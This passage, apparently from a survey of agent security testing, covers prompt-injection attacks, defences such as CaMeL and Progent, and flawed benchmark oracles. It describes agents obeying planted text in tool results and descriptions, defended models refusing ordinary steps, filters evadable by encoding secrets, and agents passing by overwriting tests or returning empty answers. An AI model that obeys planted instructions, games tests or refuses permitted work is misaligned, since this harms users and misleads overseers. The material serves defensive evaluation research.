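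The size of that rise is uncertain because the two averages come from different cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but ran the adaptive ones, which need many more resources, on 40 cases they call a "vulnerable subset". If those 40 are easier to attack, the success rate would rise even if adapting had no effect. Their results for Qwen3-4B also suggest that the choice of cases matters, because a similar gap appeared when there was no defence to get round. A group of fixed attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time and one adaptive attack 57.5%. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would separate the effect of adapting from that of the choice of cases. It is more certain that adapting raises the success rate than by how much, since Ma and colleagues also found large increases with a different method.

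A natural response is to train the model on the adaptive attacks. He, Wang and colleagues tried this with texts from an attacker that learns by trial and error, but the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The attacker had settled on variations of two kinds of wording that worked, so the model learned to recognise those two. The team's own defence rewards the attacker for variety and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. It kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, though the team ran those attacks itself.

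### What protection costs

Some defences block attacks but also prevent the agent from completing some ordinary tasks. In Ma and colleagues' tests with no attack present, PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they blocked harmless text that the agent needed. DRIFT reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate from 70.2% to 45.6%. Defences enforced outside the model resisted AutoDojo better, but the most effective of them, CaMeL, also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models.

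In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) identified one way training does this damage. A model that has learned to distrust instructions in tool results may also ignore legitimate ones. In one of their examples, an agent has to change a password and a tool returns the verification code. The original model enters the code and finishes. The defended model stops and asks the user for the code, even though it was told to complete the task without further help. In the airline case, a similar agent would read "fare difference must be paid before the change is confirmed" and go no further.

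An attack test won't show this problem, and a model that has it can even score better. SecAlign++, an earlier training method, lowered attack success against the model Nemotron on AgentDojo to 4.0% after 313 training steps and to 0.7% after 625. Between those two points, the model's score on a set of short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. A team that compared the two versions by attack success alone would have chosen the later one, despite its much lower programming score.

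How much a defence lowers performance on ordinary tasks also depends on which tasks the testers pick. Prompt sandwiching lowered the Gemma model's score on AgentDojo's harmless tasks only from 84.5% to 83.5%. On a test of conversations that require several rounds of tool calls, it lowered the score from 57% to 33%.

RAISED is designed to avoid these drawbacks by training the model to predict the same next words with the planted text as it would without it. On Gemma, this lowered attack success in AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by one point. Under attack, the agent completed 80.5% of the users' tasks, up from 64.0%, which rules out the possibility that attacks failed simply because the agent had stopped working. All of these figures come from fixed attacks.

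### When the attacker learns nothing

Dhouib and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on their models using PISmith, which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a batch of texts, receives a reward for those that work, and becomes more likely to write similar ones. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward was zero throughout training. Without any successes, the rewards gave no indication of which texts had come closer to working, so the attacker never improved.

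They left the runs out of their results rather than present them as a 0% adaptive attack success rate. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claims to fixed attacks. This is the right reading, because a search that never gets started, like a planted text that never reaches the agent, produces a record of no successful attacks without testing the agent.

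Other researchers give the attacker more help. AutoDojo starts from texts that have already worked somewhere. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) uses a judging model to score each attempt from 1 to 10, so the attacker gets partial credit when an agent shows some inclination to obey. But on Qwen3-4B, only 52.3% of the attacks that the judge considered successful had achieved the attacker's goal, so part of the search went to texts that only seemed to work.

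Their results also depend heavily on which model writes the attacks. In one series of experiments, the attacking model had to find a single wording that would work across many tasks. Attacks written by GPT-5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, while attacks written by the smaller GPT-5-mini succeeded 0.4% of the time against the same GPT-5 agent. A tester using the smaller model would therefore have reported the agent as more than ten times safer.

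The 4.7% is also an average over attempts. GPT-5's attacks succeeded at least once on 30% of the 80 pairs of user task and attacker's goal. When GPT-5 instead wrote a separate text for each pair, the average was almost the same, 4.5%, but the attacks succeeded at least once on only about 14% of the pairs. For an attacker who can try repeatedly, this share is more useful than the average.

The model writing the attacks can refuse, too. At first, about 47% of the texts that GPT-5-mini ended up with were empty or contained only a refusal. In some other cases it wrote a usable attack but warned the target that the text was malicious. Hofer and colleagues cut the empty texts and refusals to about 23% by presenting the work as a security assessment and changing how they scored refusals. A tester who looked only at the target's behaviour would have mistaken the attacker's refusals for the target's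 resistance to attack.

The researchers could not run this attack on Gemma3-4B because they found no software for serving the model that supported its tool calls in a compatible format. They left the result blank, but a test harness that missed the problem might have recorded a series of failed attacks.

Trying an attack on an agent known to be vulnerable is a useful check on a whole search for attacks, as well as on a single text, provided the attacker has the same budget as in the real test. Attacks developed against another model are a poor substitute for a search against the agent itself. Hofer and colleagues optimised strings of odd-looking characters against Qwen3-4B and tried the successful ones on other models. The strings worked between about 22% and 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

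### The same text in a tool description

Nearly all of these experiments put the planted text in a tool's result, but an MCP server can also put it in a tool's description. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) compared the two places on 13 models in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They gave the agent one attacker-controlled tool and added identical text to either its result or its description, keeping the user's task, the harness and the check the same.

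| Model | Text in the result | Text in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Average of all 13 | 37.5% | 31.5% |

The averages are similar, but individual models differ widely in both directions. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%), the safer model became the less safe one when the text moved between tool results and descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so how these models rank at resisting text in tool results is almost no help in predicting how they rank at resisting text in descriptions.

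GPT-5.4's zero comes from 403 runs and has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI's published format for its gpt-oss models ranks tool descriptions well above tool results, and a model trained on a similar ranking might behave this way. But gpt-oss-20B itself obeyed the text more often in results than in descriptions in all four settings, so the ranking is a poor guide to what a model will do. GPT-5.4 may also not have seen the text in some or all of the runs, because a description reaches the model in every run, whereas a result reaches it only if the agent calls the attacker's tool. A log of the calls would show how many of the 403 runs tested GPT-5.4's resistance.

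How well a defence works also depends on where the instruction is planted. On the banking tasks, with three models, repeating the user's request lowered the success rate of attacks planted in tool results from 18.1% to 10.4%. Attacks planted in tool descriptions succeeded 54.6% of the time with this defence, compared with 51.1% without any. A filter that hides tools the task doesn't seem to need stopped both kinds of attack completely, but the share of users' tasks that the agents completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

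The experiment used AgentDojo's simulated tools rather than live MCP servers, and mainly one family of planted texts. A real host may rename tools, ask the user to approve calls or run the wrong server's tool, and any of these could change the rates. Still, if the airline's agent connects to servers that other people run, its testers would have to test poisoned tool descriptions separately, even if the agent scores well on poisoned remarks.

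## Safeguards in ordinary code and how far they can be tested

An airline can put ordinary code between the model and the booking system to refuse forbidden calls, whatever the model has read, including a planted remark. A programmer can test this code like any other software, because the same call and the same database always give the same result, and no language model has to run.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four such rules, called *gates*, written for the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. Some tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's written policy forbids. In 78% of the failures of an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error. A gate reads the proposed call and the current records, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason the model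 can see. The gates raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repeat with 750 runs gave almost the same gain.

A gate can still contain a bad rule, but an audit can find it. The gate for cancellations rejected 161 calls, all correctly, while only 5% of another gate's rejections were correct. The harness also lets a call through if a gate crashes, so a test suite needs cases that make the gates crash. The benchmark's oracle replays the agent's calls on a fresh database without gates, where a blocked call could go through, so Reddy and colleagues removed blocked calls from the record first.

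### A plan written before the agent reads anything

A gate checks one call at a time. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also fixes the possible sequences of calls before the agent reads any outside text. It works in five steps, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, also use as the basis of their own system:

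1. A *planner* model sees the customer's request and the tool descriptions, but no tool results. It writes the whole job as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables that the planner never sees.
3. When the program needs something from free text, a *quarantined* model reads the text and returns a value. This model can't call tools.
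4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with a written policy and refuses the call if the policy forbids it.

Suppose the customer wants an earlier flight, but not before eight, and asks the airline to send the confirmation to the email address in her booking's remarks. The planner might write this:

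```python
booking = get_reservation("QX7R2M")
flights = search_flights(booking.route, booking.date)
options = [f for f in flights if "08:00" <= f.departs < booking.departs]
if options:
    change_flight("QX7R2M", options[0].number, booking.date)
    address = quarantined_model("Find the email address", booking.remarks)
    send_email(address, booking.summary)
```

The program determines which tools can run, in what order and under what conditions. If someone plants a remark telling the agent to book an upgrade, the agent won't book one, because the program contains no such call and the planner never receives the remark.

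An attacker could instead replace the email address in the remarks with his own. The program already contains a call to `send_email`, so the fixed plan does not prevent this. But `address` carries a label showing that it came from the remarks, which many people can edit. If the policy accepts only recipients from the customer's message or her account, the interpreter refuses the call, even when the address is genuine.

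A tester can check this refusal by passing `send_email` one recipient labelled "remarks" and another labelled "customer". The best argument for moving safeguards out of the model is that a tester can try all the combinations of labels, because there are only a few, but could never try every possible remark.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) replaced some of this testing with proof in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They designed a small programming language for agents and proved that untrusted data can't influence trusted results unless the program explicitly *endorses* the data (marks it as trusted). More exactly, changing only the untrusted inputs leaves the probabilities of the trusted results unchanged, apart from runs that never finish. A computer checked the proof, which covers the same interpreter that runs the agent.

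Neither the labels nor the proof covers everything the planner reads. CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a hostile MCP server could still influence the plan by putting an instruction in a description.

### Nine defences against leaking secrets

*Output filtering*, a simpler safeguard, uses ordinary code to check the model's answer before the user sees it. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared nine configurations under more than 20,000 attacks in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, such as an authentication token, in the system prompt of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off. A second copy of the model wrote ten attacks per round and revised them based on the chatbot's answers. Each leaked secret added 0.3 to an attack's score, and leaking the chatbot's name or phrases from its instructions added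 smaller amounts.

| Defence | First score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| None | Round 9 |
| Screening of user input | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | Round 49 |
| Tags around user input | Round 84 |
| Ranking of instructions | Round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the input | Round 277 |
| Everything except the output filter | Not in 500 rounds (highest 0.1) |
| Output filter alone | Not in 500 rounds (no leaks) |
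| Everything combined | Not in 500 rounds (no leaks) |

The combination of defences without the output filter leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its top score of 0.1 means that no complete secret got out. Deep and colleagues' conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke is therefore a little too strong for this combination. The screening of user input also used fixed patterns in code, along with a model, and it was the first defence to fail. Its patterns had to cover the many ways of asking for a secret, while the output filter only had to look for known text.

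The study reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations with the filter, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000. A bigger problem is that the filter and the test oracle work in nearly the same way. The filter blocks answers that contain pieces of the system prompt, and the oracle detects a leak by searching for such pieces. If the model spelled out a token letter by letter or encoded it, the answer would pass the filter and the oracle would record no leak. The absence of recorded leaks therefore shows only that the filter reliably blocks exact copies.

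The harm was also narrow, because the attacker was the chatbot's own user, the chatbot had no tools to misuse, and only the text in its prompt needed protection. Such a filter could keep a password out of the airline agent's replies, but it wouldn't stop the agent from cancelling the wrong booking. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells testing of AI systems.

### Attacks aimed at the safeguard

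Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that researchers have mostly used fixed attacks to test safeguards outside the model. The same method had made many model-based defences look strong. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a safeguard in which ordinary code checks each tool call against a list of permissions. A language model writes that list from the user's request and can extend it as tool results come in.

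The attack targeted this model, presenting the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step to try to get it to add the action to the list. The agent used the small model Qwen2.5-7B and ran in three of AgentDojo's settings. The table gives average attack success over three runs.

| Setting | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
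| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office software | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Adapting the attack to Progent didn't raise the attack's average success rate. But Narisetty and colleagues think the adapted attack's milder wording made the agent less likely to obey it, so the low rate may reflect a weak attack. They used a single template and didn't try an attack that stays within the tool calls Progent permits. The office tasks don't show whether Progent works, because the agent ignored the planted text there even without a defence.

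Progent reduced the share of users' tasks the agent completed under the fixed attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and on Slack from 47.5% to 20.8%. The agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools of this kind.

Ma and colleagues ran a broader test with AutoDojo. Across five models, its attacks succeeded 0.5 to 7.7% of the time against Progent and at most 1.8% of the time against CaMeL. All of CaMeL's failures came from the travel tasks. Some of these may not be real failures, since Garby and colleagues mention a case where AgentDojo counted an attack as successful because the agent had quoted a hotel review word for word.

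A safeguard seems harder to attack when no model can change its rules after reading outside text. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested a policy fixed before the agent saw any planted text, and adaptive attacks never succeeded. When a language model selected the policy instead, attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios but never in the other three settings.

### False data in a permitted plan

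The interpreter can verify where a value came from, but not whether it is true. If `search_flights` wrongly lists a 6:30 departure as 8:30, the program above will book it, and every check will pass. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw this happen in a test with industrial equipment. When an agent couldn't get data for the requested machine or period, it sometimes returned data for a similar one. The program that had called it carried on, because the planner had written that program before any data arrived.

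An attacker can use false data to choose which of the plan's own branches the agent follows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this *branch steering* in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their agent operates a web browser, and its plans usually include a step for closing cookie notices. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click it and open the attacker's site, without adding any step to the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting in advance what each branch may do, such as which sites it may contact. A tester can check those limits, but an attacker can still mislead the agent within them.

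Good enforcement may leave few successful attacks. In AgentDojo's banking setting, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent. Both times, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false bill. The agent's program had endorsed the file's contents. Without that endorsement the attack failed, but the agent would also have been unable to pay a real bill.

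The enforcement was also tested less than the total of 1,296 attacks suggests. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the plan for the user's task would never contain the calls the attacker needed, so the labels mattered only in the other 47 pairs, or 423 runs. The attack success rate in those runs was about 0.5%, compared with 0.15% across all 1,296.

A fixed plan can also be so broad that it hardly restricts anything. When a user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file, the planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them. With CaMeL's policy checks switched off, the program carried out an attacker's instructions.

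### Bugs in the enforcing code

Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make CaMeL's interpreter treat the result as trusted. If the airline's planner wrote the recipient as `f"Passenger <{address}>"`, the label from the remarks could disappear and the email would go out. A test of the policy alone would still pass, because the policy itself would be correct.

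The interpreter also misses information revealed by code that doesn't run. Suppose a program sets `rich` to true, then changes it to false if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the second assignment never runs, so the interpreter doesn't mark `rich` as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low.

*PerMIT* (2026) traced successful attacks on another policy-based defence to a mismatch between two components. When the agent searched its email, the search tool marked the session as untrusted in one component, but the check on outgoing email read the other. Two of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two configurations. Testers could have found the mismatch by running the search and the check together, but not by testing each alone.

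The same is true of whole agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a main agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. Each agent used CaMeL without policy checks. The main agent put the summary inside its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. When an instruction was planted in the database, it reached that planner, which added an email to an outsider. The attack failed when the summary was passed through a separate data channel and the interpreter enforced the separation. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the separate channel.

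A rule for single calls can also miss harm that builds up over several. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planning agent that gets a protective medical marking for an aircraft, adds ammunition to its cargo and sends it across the front line. The violation is the combination of these steps, so the code must keep a history, and the code that records it can have its own bugs. For instance, if it records simultaneous effects of one call as successive events, its time limits will be wrong and no error message will appear.

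Some actions never reach the check. *ActPlane* (2026) notes that a check on tool calls covers the request but not what the tool does afterwards, such as starting another program.

### Fewer completed tasks

Stricter rules also block legitimate tasks. In Ma and colleagues' tests without attacks, the five models completed 63 to 90% of tasks with no defence and 26 to 53% with CaMeL. Garby and colleagues measured the effect of the policy checks separately. On banking tasks, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 runs without the checks and 18 with them. Another model also fell to 18 with the checks, which suggests that the rules limited the results more than the models' ability did.

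Stronger models seem to cope better with planning in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the industrial tasks without policy checks. On those tasks, CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The planner also depends on documentation of what each tool returns. An ordinary agent can work out a result's format by looking at it, but CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle the result before the tool returns it. AgentDojo's tool descriptions didn't give these formats, so the researchers had to add them. A missing format description that is harmless for an ordinary agent can therefore become an interface bug when a developer adds the safeguard.

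How much a safeguard lowers task completion also depends on the tasks. In Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, Progent lowered completion by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points, depending on the model. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it lowered completion from 46.7% to 6.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues also cite a result for CaMeL on that benchmark in which attack success and task completion were both zero.

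### What a tester can check without the model

| Part of the agent | What ordinary tests or proofs can check | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on tool calls | Each rule's verdict on allowed and forbidden calls | Whether the rules cover every harm |
| Origin labels | Whether the interpreter carries them along correctly | Whether the original label was right |
| Connection to the tools | Whether every call passes through the check | What a tool does once it is running |
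| Planner | Whether a saved plan obeys the rules | Whether the next plan will do what the user wants |
| Quarantined model | Whether its answer has the right format | Whether the answer is true |

To test the rules, *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends measuring how many of them the tests exercise, inserting faults on purpose, and using scenarios written by people who didn't write the rules, because someone who forgot a rule will probably forget to test for it. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) checks recorded runs against such rules each time developers build the software. In one example, a run gives the right product description but makes a search that the rules don't allow. A test of the final answer would miss that search, though *AgentTrustCI* can check only recorded runs.

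A change to the rules can also be easier to reason about than a change to the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that if developers only remove permissions, and the enforcing code works correctly, everything the old rules blocked stays blocked. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, so a tester would have to repeat the attacks.

The labels must be correct at the start, and testing the interpreter cannot ensure that. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems normally trust whatever the user types. If the airline's customer pastes in a paragraph from a fraudulent email, the planner will treat it as her own request.

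## Errors found in the tests themselves

Testers use an oracle, the check that decides whether a run passes, in every run, but they rarely test the oracle itself. When it wrongly passes a run, the team sees a good result and has no reason to investigate, and repeating the run usually gives the same wrong verdict. Inserting faults on purpose would show what an oracle misses. But Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles built with language models and found that researchers more often measure how closely an oracle resembles a known one.

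### A scoring function that left the answer in the database

The oracle in τ-bench has a bug that can wrongly pass runs. After a run, its scoring function does three things:

1. It takes a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it.
2. It resets the database and carries out the tool calls of a reference solution.
3. It takes a second fingerprint and compares the two.

The scoring function never restores the agent's version of the data after the reset. Suppose a customer asks for the 9:15 flight and the agent books the 6:30. The function correctly fails the agent the first time, because it took the fingerprint of the agent's data before the reset. But if a harness scores the run again, the function finds the 9:15 booking that it made itself and passes the agent.

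Junjie Chen measured the effect in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, using a harness that scored each run separately after the session had ended. Over 4,320 runs of four agents on 30 retail tasks, the harness reported a success rate of 94.3%, while the corrected rate was 65.5%. With the bug, even an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

| Agent | Original score | Corrected score |
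|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The fault appears only when another program scores the run a second time. The benchmark's own software uses the first score and doesn't read the database again, so the fault did not affect its scores.

The correction also moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third, 8.8 percentage points behind Qwen3.7-Plus (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6). DeepSeek's original lead of 0.3 points and the 1.2 points that now separate the top two agents could both be due to chance.

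Junjie Chen could not rerun the agents, because their provider doesn't keep fixed versions of its models, so Chen replayed their recorded tool calls on a clean database. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals exactly, and the 137 runs that the bug could not have affected kept their verdicts. These checks make the correction convincing, but the corrected figure of 65.5% may still be slightly too high, because the benchmark also checks the agent's replies for certain numbers and accepts one that appears inside a longer number. For example, "540" would satisfy a requirement for "54".

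The scoring function also has the side effect of adding the reference solution's tool calls to the record of the agent's actions. A user who reported this on GitHub in September 2026 found such calls at the end of 1,523 of 2,334 airline records (65.3%) in a public archive. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed a complete solution. The scores in the archive may be right, but anyone who studies the records to learn how agents behave could credit the agents with work they didn't do. Another user had proposed a fix in May that restores the database but not the list of actions, and it is off by default.

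### How to test an oracle

Junjie Chen used eight checks. Five look for unwanted side effects:

- Scoring a run must not change the database.
- Scoring it twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The order in which the harness scores runs must not matter.
- An error during scoring must be reported and leave no changes behind.
- A finished session must stay as the agent left it.

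The other three checks use known answers. An agent that does nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and an accepted alternative spelling must count as correct.

To test the checks, Junjie Chen wrote 21 faulty versions of the scoring function and ran them on τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial benchmark. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the faulty version demonstrably behaved differently from the correct one, and the checks caught 54 of these. All three misses came from one version that hides any error that occurs during scoring, so the check for errors has nothing to examine and returns "not applicable". A simpler method, scoring a run twice and comparing only the verdicts, caught none of the 57, because two verdicts can agree even when the state has changed.

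The checks caught 54 of 57 planted faults, but this doesn't predict how many unknown bugs they would find, since the same person wrote the faults and the checks. The method also didn't work on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. To confirm that a correct solution passes, a tester needs the final data it produces. AppWorld creates this data only during its own test runs, and an outside tester can't rebuild it from the saved log of calls.

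### Scores that the saved records don't support

In *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, Gao and Zhou (2026) use a method that works on AppWorld because it needs only the saved records of each run. They use a checklist to decide whether each run's records support the claimed success, contradict it or leave it open. If the records support success in a share P of runs and leave a share U open, the success rate lies between P and P + U.

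| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the records support |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% |
| τ³-bench, retail | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% |

Half of the AndroidWorld claims remain unresolved, mainly because nobody saved the phone's final state, so its wide range doesn't show that its score is wrong. The result for τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench, is more damaging. Only one of its 300 runs remains unresolved, and the reported score is still six points above the range. In 24 runs, the score conflicted with the recorded actions. For example, the benchmark can accept a run in which a required action failed.

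### Tools that report work they haven't done

Records of a run can be unreliable if the tools that produced them are faulty. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the stated behavior of 34 tools in four benchmarks with what their code does. They confirmed seven defects in tools and one in a grader.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent submits a change to a patient's record, the tool returns the message "accepted and executed successfully", but no code makes the change. This simplification is deliberate and described in the benchmark's paper, but the agent isn't told about it. The grader then treats the success message as evidence that the record changed. The published success rates for these tasks, which range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, therefore measure how often agents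 sent the right request. A careful agent that reread the record would find it unchanged and might resend the request or report a failure.

The grader for τ²-bench's telecom tasks can pass a solution when a tool has a bug and fail the same solution once the bug is fixed. A tool that adds mobile data to a phone line should refuse if the line is suspended, but a programmer had disabled that check. Bellibatlu and colleagues took 1,120 reference solutions that use the tool and altered each one to suspend the line before adding data and reactivate it afterwards. All of the altered solutions got full marks with the defective tool and failed with the repaired one. None of the unaltered solutions triggers the bug, so the experiment doesn't show how often it affects real scores.

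At least five of AgentDojo's 25 data-changing tools also behave differently from their descriptions. One cancels calendar events, but they still appear in listings that are supposed to exclude them. Another is described as emailing an invitation but never sends it. Many experiments with planted instructions rely on AgentDojo, though Bellibatlu and colleagues don't trace any published score to these defects. The true number of defective tools may be higher, because their automated checker missed most of the faults they inserted to test it. They found nearly all the defects in their main audit by reading code.

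### An agent that does nothing can pass

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues wrote a checklist based on two conditions. *Task validity* means an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. *Outcome validity* means a pass shows the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

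In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks were deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket. The correct behaviour is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. A crashed agent also leaves it unchanged, and the test can't distinguish a crash from a reasoned refusal. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed these tasks. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, above the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o.

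In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, counted one type of attack as successful if the command `SLEEP` appeared in the database log, even if the database had never executed it. This inflated scores by 32.5%.

Oracles also fail agents that did nothing wrong. The web-browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied on live websites, and changes to those sites had broken 13 of the section's 46 tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

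Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong (95% interval 10.4 to 22.0%). In 10.7% of cases the agent had succeeded but the benchmark marked its work as failed, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The error rate varied from 21.7% in WebArena and AssistantBench to zero in WorkArena, which checks the fields of business records. The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how many passes were wrong.

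### The same agent on a bigger computer

A score can change even if the tasks, tools and oracle are all correct. In an experiment described in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line problems, with six different limits on computing resources. The success rate was six percentage points higher with the loosest limits than with the strictest.

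Under the strictest limits, the system shut down any task that even briefly exceeded its memory allowance, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance reduced these errors to 2.1% but didn't raise the success rate by more than chance would explain, because most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. Raising the allowance further increased the success rate by almost four percentage points but reduced errors by only 1.6. The extra memory had made the test easier by letting agents use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

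The effect was smaller on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of less than three points unless the setups are known to match. Errors in a benchmark's tests are another reason to be cautious about small leads. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the score gaps between neighbouring agents in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified are smaller than the errors in its tests.

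### Judging models that pass failed runs

Teams often use a judging model when nobody has written a reference solution. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared such a judge, built on GPT-4.1 mini, with τ²-bench's own scoring on 2,160 airline and retail runs. The comparison shows that a consistent judge can still be a poor one. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed the same run twice, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of the runs.

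Two people labelled 120 of the runs, without seeing either verdict, to find out which was right. Their labels were weighted to represent all 2,160 runs. By this estimate, the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of runs and wrongly failed 1.8%, while the benchmark's scoring wrongly passed 7.0% and wrongly failed 11.2%.

In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. The judge passed all 11, even with the policy in its prompt. A stronger model passed six of them when its prompt left out the policy. With the policy included, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

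Im reports that a simple rule caught all 11 without using a model. The rule checks whether the database changed against whether the task called for a change, so it catches unexpected changes by definition. A fairer comparison includes all 53 runs in which the agent wrongly made a change or wrongly failed to make one. The rule caught 24 of these, the benchmark's scoring caught 40, and the judge caught between 6 and 9, depending on what it was given to read. The human labels are also uncertain on some points, since the two annotators, one of whom was Im, agreed in only 74.2% of runs on whether the agent had followed the policy, even after settling on a common criterion.

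A judge's error rate can also differ from one agent to another. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a judge built on GPT-4o accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on which agent had produced them. If an agent's true success rate is p, and the judge passes a share f of its failures and fails a share m of its successes, the reported score is:

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If two agents both succeed 70% of the time and the judge never fails a good run, an f of 4.7% for one agent and 17.9% for the other would produce reported scores of 71.4% and 75.4%. A team can correct for this only if it has measured f and m for the agent it is testing.

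Some judges do much better. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge with a written rubric agreed with a human on 96% of 941 decisions. The best judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) passed only 2 of 56 runs that people had marked as failures. But *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that 9 to 24% of verdicts were wrong for agents that operate phones. A judge's quality therefore depends on the model, the task and the instructions, so a judge that does well on one benchmark still needs to be checked on another.

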